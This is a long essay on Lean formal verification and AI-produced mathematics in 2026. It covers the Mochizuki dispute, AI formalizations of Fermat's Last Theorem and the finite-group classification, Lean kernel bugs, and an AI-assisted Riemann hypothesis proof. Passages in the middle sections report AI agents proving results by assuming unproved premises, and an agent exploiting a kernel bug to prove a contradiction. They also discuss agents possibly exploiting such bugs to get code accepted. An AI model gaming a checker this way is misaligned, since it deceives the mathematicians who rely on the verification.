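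Mochizuki is more interested in using Lean to communicate his argument than to verify it, because he considers its logic simple. He describes a vicious circle in which nobody will study the papers seriously without some confidence that they are correct, and nobody can gain that confidence without studying them. When he tells people that the difficult part is very simple, they take offence or refuse to believe that abc could follow from anything so simple. He thinks a record that a machine can check in a fraction of a second might break the circle.

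This is a reasonable hope, since Commelin had found Scholze's proof much easier to follow in Lean than on paper. But Mochizuki concedes that how well the skeletal code communicates the ideas depends on how well the reader already understands the basic set-up. The people who most need convincing would therefore get the least from it, and they also want the verification that he treats as secondary.

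### What conditional code can show

Lean accepts a proof of "if P, then Q" even if no one can prove P. In Mochizuki's toy argument from 2018, for example, Lean can confirm at once that the equation and the inequality together make *A* at most 1. This verifies the last line of algebra but not the inequality, which was the only thing in doubt.

Code that derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11.5 has the same limitation. If the assumptions include the statement that the *q*-pilot is one of the algorithm's possible outputs, the corollary follows easily and the code doesn't answer LANA's question. The assumptions could also contradict one another, and Lean would then accept a proof of any statement, including *h* ≤ 5 for every curve. To rule this out, the authors would have to define prime-strips and the other objects in full and show that actual examples satisfy the assumptions. In skeletal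 code, an object may be little more than a name, and Lean then checks only that the named pieces fit together.

Such code could still be very useful to critics, because an assumption in a Lean file has to be written down. If the code assumes the disputed identification, a reader can find it there and ask for its proof. If the code instead derives the identification from precise definitions, that would be real progress. Outsiders cannot tell which it does until Mochizuki releases the code.

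All five stages together would prove the abc conjecture itself, which can be stated in a few lines without Hodge theaters. Nobody would then need to agree about labels or histories to accept it.

### Can Lean show that a proof is missing?

The mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out in the comments on *Two Number Theory Items* that a proof assistant such as Lean can help only one side of this dispute. If Mochizuki has a correct proof, anyone who understands it and knows Lean can formalize it and settle the main controversy. But if the proof has a gap that cannot be filled, no formal proof will ever appear, and Mochizuki can blame this on Lean or the people using it. Lean cannot show that a text lacks the ingredients of a proof, because a cleverer reader might always find them there. Chow concluded that only a formal disproof of abc could refute such a defence, and he did not think anybody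 believed one existed.

Chow was also pessimistic because nobody on Mochizuki's side seemed interested in formalization. When he learned of the October 2025 report, he withdrew that objection and called Mochizuki's enthusiasm "a very hopeful sign". He had suggested that spending several million dollars on a Lean proof might settle the matter in practice, since a failure after so much spending would be obvious even to non-mathematicians.

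Easier formalization with AI could have a similar effect. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The easier it becomes to formalize a correct proof, the more a failed attempt should lower confidence in the proof being tested. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Mochizuki's proof is complete. If an attempt to formalize a complete proof would succeed only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the reader's estimate to about 47%. If it would succeed 90% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to about 9%.

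The numbers are only illustrative, and the success rate for IUT is probably lower than for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof many people had already explained and simplified. An AI system given Mochizuki's papers would first have to work out what the definitions mean, and Mochizuki could say that it had got them wrong. Chow's logical point therefore still holds, but the excuse that formalization takes too much work is already much weaker than it was in 2025.

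Chow's argument also leaves out the steps between the papers and the final theorem. Corollary 3.12 could be false even if abc is true, and a single curve that violated it would disprove it. LANA's compatibility condition may also be refutable. AI systems have become good at finding counterexamples. In the same post as the LANA report, Woit mentioned one they found to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about reversing polynomial maps. Mochizuki could reply that a refuted statement was not what he had meant, but that would be difficult if his own group had written the statement in Lean. Releasing the code would therefore make his claim easier to test as well as easier to explain.

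An AI system might also prove abc in an entirely different way. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved within a few months. A different proof would settle the conjecture without showing that the argument Mochizuki published in 2021 was complete.

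## Computers check the inherited proofs: Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification, 2026

Nobody has yet formalized Mochizuki's argument, but in 2026 AI agents formalized two long proofs that mathematicians already accepted. Anthropic's Claude finished formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in August, and agents directed by the company Axiom finished the classification of the finite simple groups in October. The first formalization revealed no mistake in the mathematics, but the second showed that a forty-year-old published argument was wrong.

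### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude followed Wiles and Taylor's proof as Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor set it out in 1995. The main argument supposes that there is a solution with no common factor whose exponent is a large enough prime *p*, and derives a contradiction:

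1. The three powers form an abc triple, so they give an elliptic curve, *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a<sup>p</sup>*)(*x* + *b<sup>p</sup>*), called the Frey curve.
2. The curve has *p*² points that give zero when *p* copies are added. Work by Barry Mazur shows that the Galois group cannot preserve a smaller group of *p* of these points.
3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, which means that a series called a modular form predicts how many solutions its equation has modulo almost every prime.
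4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then produces another modular form, of a type called level 2. No modular form of the required kind has level 2, so the solution cannot exist.

A smaller curve, *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*², shows what modularity means. Its modular form has level 11 and begins *q* − 2*q*² − *q*³. For every prime *p*, the coefficient of *q*ᵖ is *p* minus the number of solutions to the curve's equation modulo *p*. The equation has four solutions modulo 2 and four modulo 3, so the coefficient of *q*² is 2 − 4 = −2 and the coefficient of *q*³ is 3 − 4 = −1.

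According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University that maps which theorem statements depend on which others. An agent could prove one statement while assuming those it depends on, and leave the rest to other agents. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones. One agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that another had only reasoned about.

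The run lasted from 7 to 17 August. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no other mathematics. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a human project to formalize the theorem since 2024. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he congratulated Anthropic and explained why he still had work to do. Claude's main argument covers only primes from 17 upwards, but a Lean proof already existed for the "regular" primes, which include all the smaller odd primes. Buzzard follows a more modern proof. He had promised his funder to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s, and the new code goes further by proving everything. But he had also promised to add basic objects from number theory to Mathlib and to write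 a document in which people can explore the modern proof.

Buzzard wrote that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the formalization, since he was already 99.9% sure the proof was correct. He was more interested in what the same methods might reveal elsewhere. He worries about papers in his field that rely on results "known to the experts", and expects machines to reveal what those papers actually assume.

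Other results in the code are narrower than their names suggest. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared selected parts with the papers, using one AI agent to list the differences and a second to check the list. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define modular curves geometrically, for example by a map from a standard curve. The Lean definition requires only matching coefficients, as in the example above. A theorem connects the two definitions, but Asher could not find it in the code. Some other statements apply only to the Frey curve.

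None of the differences Asher examined was a mistake in the code or the papers. The restricted results are enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the kernel has checked every step from them to the conclusion. But a mathematician who needs Ribet's theorem for another curve cannot get it from this code.

### From four theorems to the whole classification

The classification was harder to formalize because its proof is scattered over hundreds of papers with different notation and unstated assumptions. A group at Tsinghua University built a system called FormaTheoria to work directly from such papers (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). It finds the results a proof depends on, translates them, proves them in Lean and refers doubtful passages to a person.

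Between 22 January and 2 August 2026, FormaTheoria formalized four theorems, each building on the last. The first was Feit and Thompson's odd-order theorem, which had taken Gonthier's team about six years in Rocq. The others were Glauberman's Z* theorem, the Brauer–Suzuki theorem and the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which all concern involutions or the subgroups that contain them. The code is over 994,000 lines long and draws on 1,037 pages from 15 books and papers. Its longest chain of dependent results has 458 levels. Even so, Zhou Yuan of FormaTheoria thought formalizing the full classification was still a very long way off.

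Axiom finished it less than three months later. Its engineers and mathematicians gave dozens of agents a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and the agents started on 2 October. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. About 1.2 million of these came from an existing project, Qiuzhen-CFSG, which appears to be the Tsinghua group's code.

The agents often proved something other than what the project needed. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) compares this to proving that a bridge can carry a heavy lorry by first assuming that its piers are strong enough. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on such unproved assumptions. On 13 October the agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone. The team then split the remaining problems into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the pieces would fit together.

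The agents also found hundreds of discrepancies in the literature. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries or missing conditions, but Axiom considers 34 noteworthy. One is in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, which closed the famous gap in 2004. One of its lemmas equates two quantities, but for one small matrix group the first is 1 and the second is 2. The lemma holds with an inequality instead, but a later step used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

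### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious problem was in John Walter's proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, published in 1986. The theorem concerns Brauer's plan to identify a simple group from the centralizer of an involution. A centralizer may contain a normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, which makes the centralizer harder to recognize, so group theorists needed to know which groups can cause this difficulty.

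For a group *G*, *O*(*G*) denotes the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) calls *G* unbalanced if it has an involution with centralizer *C* such that *O*(*C*) is not contained in *O*(*G*).

The alternating group on seven objects is unbalanced. One of its involutions swaps objects 1 and 2 and also swaps 3 and 4. The centralizer of this involution has 24 elements, and three of them, the identity and the two cycles of objects 5, 6 and 7, form a normal subgroup of the centralizer. But the whole group is simple and has an even number of elements, so its own *O*(*G*) contains only the identity. The alternating group on five objects is balanced, because the centralizer of an involution there has four elements and its only subgroup of odd order is the identity.

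Gilman and Solomon (1979), in *Finite Groups with Small Unbalancing 2-Components*, stated the theorem when it was still a conjecture. Roughly, it says that every unbalanced group contains a piece that causes the imbalance, and that this piece is a group of Lie type over a field of odd size, an alternating group on an odd number of objects, or one of two individual groups.

Walter's proof involved a certain family of simple groups. He assumed that if an involution acts on a group in this family, any simple group appearing among the elements that the involution leaves unchanged is also in the family.

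The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49). Its elements are two-by-two matrices with determinant 1 and entries from the field of 49 elements, with each matrix treated as equal to its negative. Raising every entry to the seventh power preserves sums and products in this field. Doing this twice gives the 49th power, which leaves every entry unchanged, so the operation is an involution. It fixes seven elements of the field, and the matrices with entries among those seven form a smaller simple group, PSL₂(7). But Walter's family excludes PSL₂(7) because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime one less than a power of two.

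The counterexample breaks Walter's argument but doesn't make the theorem false. Switching to the second-generation proof would have added a great many new dependencies, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Axiom's team instead consulted Lyons and Solomon, who had co-written that proof, and Solomon's work from 1976 suggested another route. The agents then proved a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", which shows that the relevant simple group survives when one passes between certain subgroups. Together with known results, this gave the form of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs. After the formalization, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter repair that uses first-generation methods and doesn't need the new theorem.

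The experts were right to trust the classification theorem, since correcting all 34 discrepancies left the list of groups unchanged. The shorter repair also supports Aschbacher's view that most errors in the proof would be easy to fix. But it now seems much less likely that somebody would have noticed a serious error. Group theorists knew that Walter's papers contained mistakes, and Gorenstein had admitted that he could not follow one of the papers. Yet apparently nobody pointed out in forty years that this step of Walter's 1986 argument fails.

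The repair also bears on Steingart's worry about losing the proof when its authors are gone. Axiom could still ask the person who had developed the idea it needed fifty years earlier. The team might have found the shorter route without that help, but it found that route only afterwards.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean

Lean accepts a proof after checking that the formal statement follows from the axioms by permitted steps. A reader needs to know more than this, and Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) sets out four questions to ask about a Lean project, especially one written by AI.

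**Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?** Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can see this at once, but longer statements are much harder to check. OpenAI released roughly 290 theorems with Lean code in October, and Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result.

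The statement of the classification needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. These definitions are in Tau Ceti, a Lean library written by AI. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was Axiom's proof of it.

This is good evidence that the list is not too short. If a definition had left out a sporadic group, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But the formal theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, which would still be true if the list also included a group that doesn't belong. In the extreme case, defining "sporadic" to cover every group not otherwise listed would make the theorem trivial.

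To rule this out, someone has to check the definitions or prove that the listed groups have the expected properties. The agents proved, for example, that the Monster is simple. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the infinite families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and simplicity. Proving that these groups match the corresponding ones in Tau Ceti would be a useful further check.

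Lean has checked the whole proof only once the whole project compiles. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling the Fermat code, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory. Even on that machine, the code took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib.

**Which axioms does it use?** Lean can list them. The project page for *odd-order*, a separate proof of Feit and Thompson's theorem, shows such a list with Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these allow one to treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any collection that has one, and treat related objects as the same. If the author had skipped a step or declared the theorem to be an axiom, the list would have an extra entry. The list would not show an assumption made in the theorem's statement, like the one about the bridge's piers.

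Anthropic checked the Fermat code with two outside tools, and both accepted the proof. One, comparator, confirmed that the code proves the statement in a short reference file and reran the whole proof through Lean's kernel. The other, nanoda, is a separate version of the kernel written in a different programming language.

### A false proof that Lean accepted

Lean's kernel had a serious bug in the summer of 2026. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in arithmetic. Lean accepted the disproof although it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers released a fix within an hour.

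According to the July release notes from Lean (2026), the bug also got past comparator, which relies on the same kernel. Nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Users therefore had to update both programs.

More problems came to light in August, some through OpenAI's internal models. One involved the kernel's equality test, which sometimes fails to match two equal expressions. The kernel combined earlier matches, so after matching A with B and B with C it would accept A and C as equal, even if a direct comparison had failed. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to prove a contradiction. The August notes from Lean (2026) also describe a false proof, based on another bug, that nanoda accepted too.

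These bugs are unlikely to affect an ordinary proof, because triggering them takes very unusual code. An AI agent trying to get its code accepted might still stumble on one. Asher's comparison makes this less likely for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the code follows the known argument closely, with no unexplained shortcut to the conclusion. The classification code has had less outside scrutiny, and Axiom calls its own review a self-assessment.

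The logic behind Lean is better established than the program. In his October assessment, Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner on type theory, the kind of logic that Lean uses. Werner showed that ordinary set theory can be translated into a type theory of this kind, and that a version of that type theory can be translated back into set theory if one assumes some additional very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also give a contradiction in set theory with those added sets. This is a reason to trust Lean's rules, but the kernel could still apply them incorrectly.

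### Verification and canonisation

Sidharth Hariharan, who has worked on formalizing the theorem about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, distinguishes verification from canonisation. Verification establishes that a proof is correct, while canonisation puts its definitions and results into a standard form that others can understand and build on.

A formal proof can still need work after a computer has checked it. In March 2026, the company Math Inc. announced an AI-written formal proof of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions. Hales reports that it had about 500,000 lines, later cut to about 200,000. The longer version was just as valid, but the shorter one is easier to maintain. Anyone who wants to reuse its definitions also needs to know that they are general enough and fit the rest of the library.

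The Fermat code still needs most of this work. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude described the code as "not readable as mathematics". About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Moving the project to a newer version of Lean meant changing 7,620 proof files, about a quarter of the total. Mathlib's maintainers also want general theorems, and expect contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. They already had more than 2,600 contributions waiting in mid-2026.

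Unlike the original papers, Axiom's code comes with an interactive map of the proof, so a mathematician who cites the classification can trace which results it depends on. The map doesn't explain why those results are true, but it makes missing pieces much easier to find than they were in 1980.

Claude suggested that people could develop some components of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for Mathlib, using the machine-written files as a reference instead of copying them. These components include modular curves and other objects that Mathlib still lacks. Buzzard's project, which has funding until September 2029, is already adding such material.

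## Proofs written by AI that no one can yet explain, 2026

Nobody can comfortably read Claude's Fermat code or Axiom's classification code, but both formalize proofs that people had written and experts mostly understood. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems also proved theorems that nobody had proved before. When the code for one of these proofs is hard to follow, readers have no older paper to consult.

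### 722 papers from OpenAI

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize of $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where quantities such as speed grow without limit. The AI proved that it can, and OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean formalization.

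On 6 October it released another 722 papers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, counts 377 results and reports that almost all of them came from a simple prompt. According to Xena, Kevin Buzzard's blog, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Three of the roughly 400 papers without code were retracted because of a sign error. That number depends on how many of the papers anyone has read closely, so it isn't an error rate.

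Even a paper with Lean code can be hard to judge. One claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive by itself, and OpenAI never said the code proved more.

Lean code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen analysed the Navier–Stokes result and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This mismatch does not make the theorem less certain, but someone who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be learning an argument that no machine has checked.

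### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has real part ½. If it is true, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *x*.

The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … to complex numbers *s*. Each of its zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to *x*, and the wave's height grows roughly like *x* to the power of the zero's real part. When *x* is a trillion, a real part of ½ gives *x*<sup>1/2</sup>, or a million, while a real part of 0.9 would give about 63 billion. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The difference is about 130, and if the Riemann hypothesis is true, it can be at most about 550.

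OpenAI's October papers included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, called the proofs the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. He predicted that a team of people and AI might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

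It took about six weeks. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, which he had produced with Claude. The code proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions. These functions describe the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37.

There was no paper. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered a large part of the mathematics around it. He had asked Claude for a version in ordinary language, but called the result unreadable "slop" and said it ran to more than 250,000 pages. The first theorem in that version began with the statement that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

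A few days after the page count became famous, Alpöge said it had been a joke. 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) reports that he had expected mathematicians to see the humour. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge as saying he had set out to "lengthmaxx", since nothing he could produce would be readable anyway. Even 60,000 pages is four times the highest estimate for the original proof of the classification. Alpöge thought most of it would prove unnecessary and plans to write a proper version once he has simplified the argument.

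### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Experts usually ignore them or need months to find the mistake. This time, Lean users around the world started compiling the code within hours.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the project's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with a definition there. Nanoda, the separately written kernel that had also checked the Fermat code, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

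The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered yes to all four questions Buzzard had published eight days before the release. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib.

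That statement is easier to trust than the one for the classification, whose definitions perhaps nobody has checked. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier, as part of a general project on such functions. Loeffler and Stoll had no proof to tailor the statement to, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it.

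The remaining worry was a bug in the kernel, since both Lean and nanoda had accepted the same false proof that summer. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, had just built a checker called con-leche, which gives better protection than running several checkers (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). It comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Con-leche and a second verified checker, con-ron, both accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

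Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped to check a proof it had helped to write. This would be a problem if nobody else had repeated the checks. But anyone with a large enough computer can run them without using Claude or trusting Alpöge, Sutherland or Anthropic.

### A substitute for derivatives

According to Alpöge, the proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about equations modulo a prime *p*. For a suitable equation in two unknowns, the number of solutions modulo *p* differs from *p* by at most a fixed multiple of √*p*. This is a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different number system, and mathematicians have been able to prove it since the 1940s. Stepanov's way of limiting the number of solutions is simple in outline:

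1. Construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution with high multiplicity. For example, (*x* − 2)³ is zero at 2 with multiplicity 3.
2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, if we count each one as many times as its multiplicity.
3. If every solution has multiplicity at least *m*, there are at most *D*/*m* solutions. A polynomial of degree 1,000 with multiplicity 50 at each solution therefore allows at most 20.

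We can find the multiplicity of a polynomial's root by taking derivatives. The polynomial (*x* − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at 2, but its third derivative is not. There is no natural way to differentiate a whole number such as 12, so Stepanov's method did not carry over to ordinary primes.

Alpöge and Claude instead use theta lifting, which turns one modular form, or a more general function of the same kind, into another with different symmetries. They apply it repeatedly, and each lift substitutes for one more unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts to handle the primes up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for *X* = 1,000,000. Alpöge expected this detail alone to astonish other number theorists.

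He also gives OpenAI some credit. He had recognized Stepanov's method, without the multiplicity, in one of its arguments, and the timeline Claude compiled for him begins with this idea on 6 October. If his account is right, a person had already understood an AI's argument well enough to use it for something bigger.

Alpöge says, however, that he has little mastery of automorphic forms on larger groups, which the later steps need. For those steps he partly paraphrased a summary by Claude, and he warned that it might make no sense. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist in France, wrote after a first look that the code contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge and Nuccio identify the tools but do not explain why a chain of lifts behaves like multiplicity. Specialists have started to work on that question. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge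 lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### A 940-page manuscript

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. It claims to prove the same generalized hypothesis and uses no AI. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reading it for months, and they had meant to wait another year. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models.

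The draft does not yet prove anything. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo himself considers it far from ready. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), called posting it a bad idea because it lent Vakil's authority to the claim and let the press describe a battle between people and machines. He doubted the draft for other reasons but did not put much weight on the AI reports, since ChatGPT often reports easily fixed errors as serious.

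If Masullo can repair the draft, it will be valuable even though the theorem is no longer open, because it uses a completely different argument that its author can explain. Nobody can yet explain the finished proof, although it is certainly correct.

### How far people have got with digestion

Digesting a correct proof means reworking it until people can follow and reuse its ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results, all announced on 20 November, by how fully their proofs had been digested. All three involved Alpöge and heavy use of AI.

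The proof that mathematicians had digested most shows that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can produce a singularity. It has a readable paper. A similar result for Navier–Stokes, with no outside force pushing the fluid, was second. Its proof follows a strategy experts had expected, which is to find an approximate solution by computer and then show that an exact one lies close to it, but the paper still needed a proper rewrite. The Riemann proof was last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected that digesting it would take some time, but thought having a human author to ask would help.

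Tao had already written about an easier case in August. The Heil–Ramanathan–Topiwala (HRT) conjecture is about copies of a signal, such as a sound, made by delaying it or shifting its frequency. Each combination of a delay and a frequency shift corresponds to a point in the plane. The conjecture is that if a sound dies away over time, no finite number of different copies can cancel out completely, however we adjust their volumes. A pure tone does not die away, and adding a copy delayed by half a period cancels it.

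Four mathematicians, Faulhuber, Petersen, van Velthoven and Voigtlaender, used AI to help find a counterexample with 12 copies. Tao (2026), in *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, compared it with what people had already proved:

- The conjecture holds if all the points lie on a regular grid. In the counterexample, 11 of the 12 lie on a grid of whole-number delays and half-unit frequency shifts, and one does not.
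- It holds for any three copies. The counterexample has 12, which Tao considers only a little beyond the known cases.
- It holds if the signal dies away fast enough. The new signal is smooth and dies away quickly, but not quickly enough for that theorem to apply.

This comparison helps a specialist see where to look next, for example at whether fewer copies would be enough. Tao knew the background because he had once tried the conjecture, without much progress. The authors had also done much of the work of making the argument understandable before he started. They wrote the final version by hand, with an overview and a discussion of earlier work, and checked the result numerically.

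David Harvey of the University of New South Wales had a much harder time with one of OpenAI's October papers, which gives a faster way to multiply large whole numbers. The method taught in school takes about *n*² steps to multiply two numbers with *n* binary digits. Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had reduced this to about *n* log *n* in 2021. For a million digits, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Most experts thought *n* log *n* was the best possible.

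The new paper claims that about *n*(log *n*)<sup>1−ε</sup> steps are enough, where ε is 2<sup>−182</sup>. This will never save anyone time, because log *n* itself would need about 6 × 10<sup>54</sup> binary digits before the number of steps was halved. But for large enough *n*, the improvement is far larger than any made since 1971, and it means that *n* log *n* was not a natural barrier.

Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, describes trying to understand the algorithm. He started to read the paper proposing it but soon gave up, then spent two weeks asking Claude Fable 5.1 about it. He could not follow its explanations at first, but he kept asking until parts of the argument made sense. He ended with a "tentative belief that the main result is possibly correct", although he had understood only a small fraction of the paper and had not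 checked most of the details.

Hardly anyone was better prepared to read the paper than Harvey, since it builds directly on his own algorithm. Meanwhile, Fable could read the whole paper within minutes and answer detailed questions about it. Harvey argues that "understand" is the right word for this, because he would judge a colleague's understanding the same way. He also wondered whether the paper was badly written or just written for readers unlike him, and suggested asking AI systems to "explain it to me like I'm human".

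Harvey was trying to judge the result as well as understand it, and to judge it he depended on Fable much more than Tao depended on anyone. Fable thought the argument was correct, and Harvey assumed that other AI systems would have found any serious mistake by then, so he was relying on testimony in both cases. As of 20 October he knew of no Lean proof, and he wrote that one would greatly increase his confidence. He does not need testimony for what he learned about the algorithm, because he can now check those parts himself.

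### Must a proof be intelligible?

Two philosophers, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, think that mathematicians should not count results like these as solutions. They wrote about Navier–Stokes in September, in a guest post on Tao's blog (De Toffoli and Duede (2026), *After Math*), and returned to the subject after the Riemann proof. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The word "proof" covers two things. A logical proof is a derivation that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that experts can grasp, share and use again.
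2. In the past, nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas, so the two usually came together.
3. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.
4. A real solution to a mathematical problem needs both.
5. The AI systems have supplied only the logical part, so they have answered the questions without solving the problems.

Their distinction between the two kinds of proof is useful, and hardly anyone disputes it. The claim about the past is mostly right. The 2016 proof about Pythagorean triples already contained far more logic than ideas, but people had at least designed the search. The Riemann proof goes further, since its author says he did not understand all of the main argument.

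The dispute is about whether a solution has to be intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede quote the Clay Institute, which wrote about Navier–Stokes that a proof is wanted because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding". They also consider a grand idea without a complete proof a failure, and cite the complaint that Thurston's unfinished proofs had become a roadblock. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that proofs are special because they give us reasons to believe a theorem that do not depend on testimony, since in principle anyone can check a proof alone.

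The last point is weaker against Lean than they need it to be. A reader who runs con-leche at home relies on a machine for the Riemann hypothesis, but not on anyone's word. Before 2026, a reader who accepted the classification had to trust dozens of authors, some of whom had made serious mistakes. If we want to avoid relying on testimony, the 17 million lines improve on much of the published literature.

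Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. Calegari replied by asking whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. In Calegari's view, Conrad was thinking of a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case. He borrowed an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, in which Alpöge has found a book in an enormous library and taken it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. Calegari kept his conclusion, "Now the work on RH can begin," though he later agreed with a critic that the image makes Alpöge sound too passive.

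One of his readers pointed out that nobody understands the whole classification either, and mathematicians accepted it anyway. The comparison is only partly fair, because whoever wrote each page of the classification understood it, while there may be long stretches of the Riemann proof that no person has ever followed.

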